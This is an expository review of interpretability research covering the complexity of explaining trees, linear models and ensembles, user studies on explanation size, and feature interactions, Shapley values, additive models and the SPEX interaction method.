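- **coNP-complete:** a single counterexample is easy to check, but ruling out all counterexamples may require a huge search.
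- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** even checking a proposed solution can be hard, because it may mean ruling out all counterexamples.
- **#P-complete:** the task is to count all the solutions, which researchers believe to be harder still.

Trees do better than multilayer networks on every question, as most people would expect. For example, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved, even if the branch that leads to approval is far from the applicant's own path. It works upward from the leaves and records, at each node, the fewest features that must change to reach approval from there.

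Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall. For a perceptron, the smallest reason for a prediction (the fewest feature values that guarantee it) is easy to find because each feature contributes separately to the score. A program can rank the features by how strongly their current values support the prediction, then fix them in that order until the remaining ones can no longer reverse it. A tree has no such ranking because the importance of one feature can depend on the values of others.

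Counting the approved inputs is easier for a tree than for a perceptron because every input ends at exactly one leaf, so a program can count the inputs at each approving leaf and add up the results. For a perceptron, the task amounts to counting the selections of items that fit into a knapsack with a weight limit. This is less difficult than it appears in the table, because counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, and a good approximation is always possible. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of multilayer networks.

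Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change is harder to find for deep networks with 36 layers than for shallow ones with six, provided that the weights have limited precision and a further unproved assumption holds.

### Forests and boosted trees

People often combine many trees to get better predictions. A random forest takes a vote among its trees. Boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A reader can still follow a path in each tree, but no single path determines the prediction.

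Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that trees lose their computational advantage when several are combined and a prediction no longer follows a single path. On all four questions in the table, combinations of trees are in the same complexity class as multilayer networks. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, take polynomial time to compute for one tree but are #P-hard for a combination, even if the features are independent.

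All these questions remain hard even when each tree is limited to a small, fixed size, because enough small trees can together represent very complicated rules. If the number of trees is fixed instead, all the questions take polynomial time except finding the smallest reason, which is already hard for one tree. Finding an irreducible reason is also feasible.

The algorithms are polynomial only when the number of trees is fixed, because they take time on the order of mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. With 100 leaves per tree, this is a million steps for three trees but 10²⁰⁰ for a hundred trees. Linear models are worse in this respect, since combining just two of them makes it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change.

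Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees over many shallow ones if they want explanations that are easy to compute. Someone choosing for a human reader would do almost the opposite, because a person can take in a tree of depth four at a glance but not one of depth twenty. A developer who follows the advice therefore relies on software to produce the explanations.

### Explanations for realistic inputs

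A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, give the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. A few pixels might be enough to tell the two apart in any real image, but they may still not be a sufficient reason, because some meaningless arrangement of the other pixels would change the prediction.

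It therefore makes sense to consider only realistic inputs, which can shorten reasons. If every real applicant with a guarantor earned at least $40,000, having a guarantor would be a sufficient reason in the loan tree. But it is hard to decide which inputs are realistic. For images, this usually takes a second model, often a neural network, that is much more complicated than the tree.

Amir and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector of realistic images is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. If the detector is a neural network, the tree loses its advantage on all the questions they studied. Finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, and finding the smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For the tree that recognizes digits, even an irreducible reason becomes hard to find.

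Simpler detectors can avoid this. If the detector is also a decision tree, a program can attach a copy of the original tree to each of the detector's "realistic" leaves. The combined tree is larger, but not exponentially so, and the fast methods for trees still work. Izza and colleagues can also add if-then rules about the inputs, such as "anyone with a mortgage owns a home", without making irreducible reasons hard to find. Such rules suit a lender's table better than a set of images, because few people could write down what makes pixels look like a digit. But if the predictor and detector are both linear models, finding the smallest change is already NP-complete.

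### Difficulty for computers and difficulty for people

One objection to these comparisons is that an explanation can be hard to compute but easy to understand, or the reverse. A computer might need hours to find the smallest reason, but if the answer is "you have a guarantor", anyone can understand it. A program can also quickly produce an irreducible reason with forty features. Marques-Silva acknowledges that such reasons can be much too large for people to understand in some domains. One remedy is to accept a shorter reason that makes the prediction highly probable rather than certain.

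Complexity classes describe the worst case, so they do not reliably predict how long a computer will take. Marques-Silva gives the example of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning and scheduling problems. It can take exponential time in theory but hardly ever does in practice. Programs that solve logical puzzles have made it practical to explain many random forests and boosted trees, despite the hardness results. Medium-sized and large neural networks have proved much harder to explain.

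Another problem is that complexity theory measures time relative to the size of the model. The rule "at least 11 of the 20 features are true" is short as a linear formula but enormous as a tree, and an algorithm for trees counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in that larger size. Rewriting the formula as a tree would therefore change counting from #P-complete to polynomial without making the lender's rule any easier to understand.

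Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they note that most definitions refer to people in a subjective way. They present their results as a study of how well a formal measure agrees with common opinion, and they accept that how models rank depends on the questions asked. They also suggest replacing the worst-case analysis with one that identifies what makes particular models hard to explain in practice.

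## What experiments show about how much people can follow

Papers on interpretability often justify a limit on the size of explanations with the claim that people can hold only about seven items in working memory at once. Nemecek and colleagues presumably based their range of five to nine on this claim. It comes from the psychologist George Miller, who made it in 1956, as Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

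Miller's claim is about memory, so it does not directly limit how long an explanation can be. Someone reading a decision tree on paper has to remember their place in it, but they can look up everything else.

How much fits into seven items depends on what the reader already knows, because an item can be a group of things. In an example from Lage and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people but three to anyone who recognizes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Similarly, an experienced loan officer may treat "income minus debts" as one item, while a newcomer has to keep track of two numbers and a subtraction.

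Counts of nodes or features don't capture this, but they are easy to compute. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes size as a common indicator of complexity. To find out whether such counts predict what people can follow, researchers have to test how well people use explanations of different sizes.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested how well people could follow sets of if-then rules. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them equally among six experiments. They analyzed only 367 people's answers, excluding the rest mostly for failing the practice questions.

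The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. Participants did three tasks:

- **Simulation:** use the rules to choose a recommendation.
- **Verification:** check whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation is right.

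Some participants saw rule sets of two, five or ten lines, with two or five terms in each rule's output. Others saw sets with one, three or five newly defined concepts. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study that tested only verification, included the concept "windy", which meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. A third group saw sets in which the same conditions appeared between two and five times.

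Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly. Each extra line added only about one second, and of the two settings, food and medicine, this effect was statistically significant in just one. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. The type of question often mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiments on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, whereas going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds.

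None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people dealt with harder rules by taking more time. When they imposed time pressure in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. They had also excluded most of the people who struggled with the practice questions. The results therefore show that people who can already use such rules can cope with ten lines if they have enough time, but they are little evidence of how people would cope with a tree with hundreds of leaves.

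People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions where it was used than when a separate line defined and named it. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since grouping conditions is supposed to save effort. They suggest that named concepts may have been slower because people had to consult two lines instead of one.

Familiarity may also matter. "CIA" is a useful group because people already know it, but the participants had only just learned what "windy" meant. Lage and colleagues leave this open, though they cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster when people recognized them. If familiarity is the reason, combining several tests into one question may shorten a tree without making it quicker to use, unless the reader already knows the combination.

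### Trees, tables and rules

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 researchers, university staff and students 98 questions about decision trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Seventeen of them answered only the first set of questions. Many of the respondents knew decision trees well. The trees had three to eleven leaves.

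The depth of the deepest leaf people had to reach to answer the question mattered most. When they had to classify an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased their response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and made the question seem harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves elsewhere in the tree also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial. This supports the usual defense of large trees, that a person who wants one prediction can mostly ignore the other branches.

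Respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, but found an unusual property of a class, such as a bird's inability to fly, only 72.8% of the time. On that harder task, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. A decision tree with at most eleven leaves can therefore be easy to use for predictions but still hard to learn from.

A decision tree's rules may be easier to follow as a table. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared binary trees and two kinds of rules with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the outcome for each. People who used the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident, and most preferred them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats.

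This doesn't settle which format is best in general, since Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Tables can also become too large. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so a table of them is readable only if most of them can be merged.

A 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson is weak evidence that people can find larger models easier to understand, although researchers sometimes cite it for that claim. In the study, 50 students compared pairs of models produced by three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. The study recorded their opinions and did not test whether they could use the models. Later descriptions of the result also differ. Lage and colleagues cite the study as finding that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable, whereas Piltaver and colleagues report that it found a negative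 correlation between complexity and understandability.

Some better evidence supports the more modest claim that an explanation can be too short. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Kulesza and others, which found that people needed fairly complete explanations to accurately understand how a recommendation system worked.

### Seeing how a model works

People want simulatability from a model, but they may also want to make better decisions with it or notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested all three in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

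Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of one of four versions of a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' predictions agreed for nearly all the apartments, so any differences in behavior should come from how the researchers presented the model.

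In the first experiment, all but a control group of the 1,250 participants used a model and guessed its prediction before seeing it. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. They needed to remember little more than $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who could see all eight weights guessed least accurately, even compared with those who could see none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

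Being able to predict the model's output did not help people make better decisions. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. For typical apartments, participants would have done better on average if they had accepted the model's predicted price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, although seeing it might have been expected to help them notice the problem. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

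Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this was due to information overload, in which the weights took up people's attention and kept them from noticing that the apartment was odd. The other two experiments are broadly consistent with this. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before learning about the model, and the visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model. With it, the difference disappeared for one unusual apartment and was no longer significant for a more extreme one.

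However, "overload" may be too strong a word. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so two visible weights were enough to produce the effect, far fewer than any limit of seven items. The researchers did not measure overload directly. Distraction would explain the results equally well, and if distraction is the cause, shortening an explanation might not solve the problem.

Short explanations can also lead people to conclusions the explanations don't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation of simple models. Participants answered questions about information each explanation gave and information it left out. They understood lists of feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from them most often. Those who made this mistake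 tended to be overconfident. Testing only whether people understood the information given would miss these errors.

### How many concepts people can use in an image

Some methods explain a model's predictions about images with concepts that people have words for, such as "bed" or "sofa". Existing methods used between 112 and 1,197 such concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how many of these concepts people could use.

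In one experiment, 125 people in four groups tried to work out which of four scenes, such as "bedroom", a model would predict for a photograph. Three groups saw photographs with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present. A computer used their answers to calculate a score for each scene. The fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example images for each scene.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognized | Accuracy in predicting the model |
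|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked a larger share of those present, but their accuracy in predicting the model barely changed. Perhaps the additional concepts made up for the additional mistakes. For the concept groups, a computer calculated the scenes' scores from people's answers, and the highest-scoring scene counted as their prediction. People who had to add up 32 contributions themselves would probably do worse.

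Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on what people said they preferred. They told participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would get right, and asked which explanation they would choose. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Nobody had to use 64 concepts, so the study does not show that performance gets worse beyond 32.

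These choices also show that people don't always want the shortest explanation. Sixteen concepts was the most popular option, and only about 12% chose four. Some participants said they cared most about correctness, and others looked for the point where adding concepts no longer improved it much. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for errors might accept longer explanations than the general public.

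### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's outputs for wines or mushrooms. Participants learned from a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or both. In some trials they could look at the explanation, and in others they had to rely on memory.

People who learned from a tree predicted the network's answer for mushrooms 78.7% of the time with the tree in front of them, but 63.9% of the time from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Guessing would give 50%. People who learned from weights did about equally well whether or not they could see the weights.

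The trees had a depth of two or three, so they contained at most seven questions. That may still exceed the seven-item limit on memory, because each question has a feature, a threshold and a place in the tree, and it isn't clear which of these should count as an item.

Within this narrow range, size had no significant effect. People did about as well with trees of depth three as with depth two, and with six weights as with three. The data mattered more than size. When people could see the explanation, trees worked better than weights for mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. For wine, people who had learned from weights did better from memory than people who had learned from trees. The results exclude another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test at the start, so, as in the study by Lage and colleagues, the findings describe only people who could already use the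 explanations.

Other recent studies measured mental effort, with mixed results:

- *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports no significant difference in effort between three formats among 213 people. Having an explanation in any format reduced the mental demand that people reported.
- *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system's advice on breast cancer. The most detailed version increased mental demand.
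- *Engaging with AI* (2025) scored six kinds of AI assistance by how much information people had to process. It suggests that the one with the highest score, in which the AI asked users questions, probably overloaded them.
- *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications. They found counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, less understandable than other kinds, yet these explanations reduced their mental load.

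The loan study is a reason not to treat low effort as a sign of understanding, because counterfactual explanations also made people rely more on the AI. An explanation may make a task easier by helping people think, or by letting them accept the AI's answer without much thought.

People cannot always use an accurate explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only some participants learned to predict a model well, even when its explanations were entirely correct. Making the explanations moderately less correct made people's predictions less accurate, but reducing correctness further had little effect.

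The recent studies therefore weaken the case for a universal limit such as seven, but they do not show that size is unimportant. They mostly tested small explanations and measured different things. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance.

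Designers can instead test explanations on the people who will use them. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people used decision trees to identify suspected cancer cases that needed further tests. The researchers trained a model on the results to predict how well people would understand a tree, then used it to choose between trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, choosing trees this way improved people's understanding and their classifications.

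## Feature interactions and how their number grows

A model with only a few features can still be hard to follow if the effect of each feature depends on the others. In the loan tree, for example, the effect of having a guarantor depends on the applicant's income and debts, so no single number can describe it.

### Defining an interaction

To measure an interaction, we need to know what the model predicts when some features are missing. Let v(0) be the output with no features, v(1) with only feature 1, v(2) with only feature 2, and v(12) with both. If the features are yes-or-no facts, "missing" can mean "no". For other features, we have to choose what replaces a missing one, and that choice affects the result.

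The separate effects of the two features are v(1) − v(0) and v(2) − v(0). If the features acted independently, having both would change the output by the sum of these effects. The interaction is the difference between that sum and what actually happens:

interaction = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0)

In the linear lending model, a guarantor adds 10 points and an extra $5,000 of income adds 5. Together they add 15, so the interaction is zero. By contrast, a stairwell lamp with two switches is off when neither switch is flipped, on when exactly one is, and off when both are. If on counts as 1 and off as 0, each switch alone adds 1 but together they add 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and it is the smallest case of parity.

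For three features, we start with the output for all three and remove everything that the single features and pairs already account for:

interaction = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(0)

The alternating signs are an example of inclusion-exclusion, a standard way to avoid counting overlaps twice. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the interaction of a set S is the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L) over all subsets L of S. The model's output is exactly the sum of v(0), all the separate effects and all the interactions.

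Even the small loan tree has a three-way interaction. Its features are an income of at least $40,000, debts below $10,000 and a guarantor, and an output of 1 means approval. Income and low debts have an interaction of 1, and so do income and a guarantor, because either pair is enough for approval. The interaction of all three is −1, because an applicant with all three has both pairs and would otherwise score 2 instead of 1.

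Two features that vary smoothly, as income does, interact if the effect of a small change in one depends on the value of the other. *SAILS* (2026), a paper on analyzing interactions with surrogate models, expresses this by requiring the square of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ to be above zero on average. The condition also covers larger interactions that include the pair.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that interaction and correlation, which people sometimes confuse, do not imply each other. Applicants with high incomes may tend to have high debts, for instance, but the two don't interact if a lender simply subtracts debts from income.

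Whether features interact also depends on which output we look at. A lender could reproduce the loan tree's decisions with a score that gives 2 points for sufficient income, 1 for low debts and 1 for a guarantor, and approve anyone with at least 3 points. The score has no interactions because it only adds points. Interactions appear only when the lender applies the cut-off to turn the score into a decision.

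*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar happens in medicine. The usual form of the Cox model, a standard tool for predicting how long patients survive, adds up the effects of features on the logarithm of the risk. Suppose smoking and high blood pressure each double a patient's risk. On the logarithmic scale, the two effects add up, so there is no interaction. On the ordinary scale, the risk is 1 with neither, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the same model has an interaction of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

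### Shapley values

Many explanations give each feature one number. The best-known numbers of this kind are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. To calculate them for a prediction, we add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the output changes when each feature joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average change. For n features, the formula is

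φᵢ = Σ [v(T with i) − v(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, |T|))

where the sum runs over every set T of the other features, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets with the same size as T. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates these values for machine-learning models.

Langbein and colleagues list four properties of Shapley values. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature that never changes the output gets zero. The order of the features doesn't matter, and if we add two models together, their Shapley values add too. These are sensible requirements for dividing up a total, but the result can hide how the features interact.

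For the lamp, flipping the first switch changes the output by +1 if it is flipped before the second switch and by −1 if it is flipped after it. These changes average to 0, and the same holds for the second switch, so both Shapley values are 0 even though each switch can turn the lamp on or off.

Other rules get identical Shapley values although they work in quite different ways:

| Rule | v(0) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Interaction | Shapley values |
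|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Each adds half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ and ½ |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 |

If someone has both features and loses one, the output falls to 0 under the first rule, falls to ½ under the second, and stays at 1 under the third. The Shapley values are the same under all three rules, so this person can't use them to predict what losing a feature would do.

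Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. When both features are needed, neither has a separate effect, and each gets half of the interaction. In the lamp example, each switch has a separate effect of 1 and gets half of the −2 interaction, so its Shapley value is 0.

Researchers have extended Shapley values to groups of features. The Shapley interaction for a pair is a weighted average of the pair's interaction over all sets of other features that might be present. Shapley interactions distinguish the rules in the table, but they require a number for every pair, and more numbers for larger groups.

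### How many interactions there can be

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Someone who read one interaction per second would need about three minutes to read the pairs among 20 features. For 1,000 features, the pairs would take nearly six days and the triples more than five years. A 1,000-word text has that many features if each word counts as one.

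Exact Shapley values are also hard to calculate, because they generally require the model's output for every subset of features. With 20 features, that takes over a million runs. Thies and colleagues calculate values by brute force for up to 25 features, and for more only when the model's structure allows a shortcut.

Thies and colleagues show that a set of features can interact in a decision tree only if they all appear together on some path. A tree of depth four therefore has no interactions among more than four features, and each path contributes at most six pairs. The total number of interactions can still be large if a tree has many paths, or if a forest or boosted model combines hundreds of trees.

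### Models that restrict interactions

One way to keep a model readable is to rule out most interactions from the start. A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In a linear model these curves would all be straight lines. In a GAM they can bend, so an extra $10,000 of income might change the prediction a lot for someone who earns $30,000 and hardly at all for someone who earns $200,000. In a neural additive model, a separate neural network computes each curve. Nobody has to understand the networks, because a graph of each curve shows everything its network does.

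Such graphs can reveal problems. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) mentions a GAM trained on medical records that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, probably because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home could have put those with asthma in danger.

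A GAM has no interactions on the scale where its terms are added, so some versions add a term for selected pairs of features. Explainable boosting machines, a popular example developed at Microsoft, build the curves and pairwise terms from many small trees and include only the pairs that seem most useful for prediction. People can view each single-feature effect as a line plot and each pairwise effect as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and color showing the effect, as *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes for similar models. A three-way interaction would need a stack of heatmaps, one for each value of the third feature.

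A model that includes only pairwise interactions can be useless for some rules. If each of three switches toggles a lamp and all combinations of positions are equally common, knowing the positions of one or two switches gives no information about whether the lamp is on, so a pairwise model can do no better than predict ½ every time.

The loss on real data may be much smaller. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained neural additive models on a table of bicycle rentals. The accuracy score was 0.916 with interactions of up to two features, 0.918 with up to three and 0.930 with up to four. This is only one table, and the larger interactions may not account for all of the improvement, because Refaeli and colleagues also let more features connect to each other as they raised the limit.

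Restricting interactions also makes some explanations easier to compute. In a purely additive neural model, the number of checks needed to find the smallest sufficient reason (the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction) grows only linearly. Each check may still be slow, because it has to establish what a neural network does over a whole range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears once the model allows interactions up to some small, fixed size. In the worst case, finding the smallest reason is then as hard as for an unrestricted neural network.

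The difficulty comes from overlapping interactions. If feature 1 interacts with feature 2, feature 2 with feature 3, and so on, a decision about one feature can affect the whole chain. If the features instead fall into small groups that don't interact with each other, a program can analyze each group separately, and a linear number of checks is again enough.

Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tables. Their method found smaller reasons, on average, than two methods that remove features one at a time. On a table of home-equity loan applicants, the average reason contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the other two methods. The models with small groups also predicted about as well as models that included every pair. The largest drop in the accuracy score was about 0.01, and on three tables the score rose slightly. Most pairwise interactions seem dispensable on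 these tables.

### Why separate and joint effects are hard to tell apart

A graph of a feature's separate effect can be misleading even when the model has no interactions among more than two features. Suppose having a guarantor adds 10 points to any applicant's score. The model could include these points in the guarantor graph. It could also leave that graph flat and use the heatmap for guarantor and income, adding 10 points to every cell for applicants with a guarantor. Both versions would make the same predictions, but only the first would show in the guarantor graph that a guarantor matters by itself.

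Lengerich and colleagues show that the same problem affects ordinary formulas. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side appears to have two separate effects and an interaction, while the right side has only a product and a constant.

The usual solution is a functional decomposition, which follows a fixed rule to split a model into an average, the effects of single features, the effects of pairs and so on. Lengerich and colleagues recommend functional ANOVA, which assigns as much as possible to single features and counts only the remainder as interaction. To apply it to a heatmap of a pair's effects, a program moves the average of each row into the graph for that row's feature, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero. These steps don't change the model's predictions. If the model has interactions among three or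 more features, the program starts with those that involve the most features and works down.

This rule changes which interactions look different from each other. Under the simple definition with v(0), "both features needed" has an interaction of 1 and "either is enough" has an interaction of −1. Functional ANOVA measures effects from the average rather than from v(0). If all four combinations are equally common, both interactions have the checkerboard pattern of the two-switch lamp, with the same strength and opposite signs. The rest of "both features needed" and "either is enough" consists of the features' separate effects.

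The measured effects of features and their interactions depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have both a job and savings and rejects everyone else, and the two features are independent. If 90% of applicants have savings, getting a job raises the chance of approval by 90 percentage points on average. If only 10% have savings, it raises the chance by 10 points. Under the same rule, the share of the variation in decisions that counts as interaction is about 5% if 90% of applicants have each feature, a third if half do, and 82% if only 10% do.

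Correlation makes the split ambiguous in a more serious way. If everyone with a job has savings and no one else does, a rule that requires both gives every real applicant the same result as a rule that looks only at jobs, or one that gives half a point for each. To tell these rules apart, we would have to test them on people who have one feature without the other, and no such people exist. With a weaker correlation, some do exist, but often too few to distinguish the rules.

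Langbein and colleagues compare two ways of handling dependence between features. A marginal decomposition averages over the other features as if they were unrelated to the one being studied, so it may include unrealistic combinations. A conditional decomposition averages only over values of the other features that tend to occur with the studied feature's value. Suppose a lender looks only at income, and homeowners tend to earn more. The marginal effect of owning a home is zero because the lender doesn't use that information, but the conditional effect is positive because homeowners get approved more often.

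An auditor who wants to know which features the lender uses should therefore prefer the marginal version. Someone who wants to predict which groups will get loans may find the conditional version more useful. Since neither version is the only correct one, a report of "the effect" of a correlated feature means little unless it specifies which was used. The same is true of Shapley values, which come in both versions.

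### Finding interactions in language models

Interactions are unavoidable in language models because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that reads "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately, such as LIME and SHAP, treat "never" and "fails" as positive. Most people would consider each word negative on its own and see that the praise comes from the combination.

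Earlier methods for finding interactions checked every group of words up to a certain size, which limited them to about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000. The inputs can be words, sentences or parts of an image. It works as follows:

1. **Hide some of the words.** A program replaces some of the words with a placeholder and records the model's output, such as a score for how positive the review is. It does this for many different choices of words, called masks. The example has six words and therefore 64 possible masks.
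2. **Treat the output as a function of the mask.** We can write any such function as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term adds a fixed amount if an even number of the words in its group are visible and subtracts the same amount if the number is odd. This is a version of the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into pure tones. The two-switch lamp needs only a constant of ½ and a term of −½ for the pair.
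3. **Assume that few terms matter.** Kang and colleagues expect most terms to be close to zero, and the large ones to involve only a few words, usually fewer than five.
4. **Sort the terms into groups.** SPEX chooses 256 masks in a pattern that makes many terms indistinguishable, so that their amounts add up. Instead of an astronomical number of separate terms, there are now 256 totals. If few terms matter, many of these totals will contain only one large term. SPEX does this with three different patterns, so that two large terms that end up together in one pattern will probably be apart in another.
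5. **Identify the large terms.** A total doesn't reveal which words are responsible. SPEX therefore changes all the masks in the same way, by hiding certain visible words and revealing certain hidden ones, and checks whether the total changes sign. The sequence of sign changes identifies the term. Smaller terms can cause some false signs, so SPEX chooses the changes according to an error-correcting code of the kind that engineers use to repair damaged digital messages.
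6. **Subtract and repeat.** After finding a term, SPEX subtracts it from the other totals that contain it. This may leave another large term by itself, which SPEX can then identify.

The result is a formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. The number of model calls grows slowly with the length of the text. In the main experiments, SPEX needed about 16,000 calls for the shortest texts, 31,000 for texts with around 100 inputs and 43,000 for those with 1,000 or more. For a short text, trying every mask would take fewer calls. A review with 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks.

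Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the formula's R² on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods that score words separately by up to 20%. These are the results for movie reviews:

| Words in the review | Terms SPEX kept | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
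| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

For short reviews, methods that check every group of up to three or four words did about as well as SPEX, but SPEX still works when those methods would take too long. However, a high R² doesn't show that the formula matches the model's reasoning. Random masks also hide about half the words, so the test measures how the model treats badly damaged reviews more than how it responds to small changes to the original.

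Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the well-known trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would save five people, so that the trolley was heading away from them and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake mainly to the word "trolley", which occurred twice. SPEX found a strong interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Perhaps the model associated this combination of words with the original problem and gave the usual answer to it.

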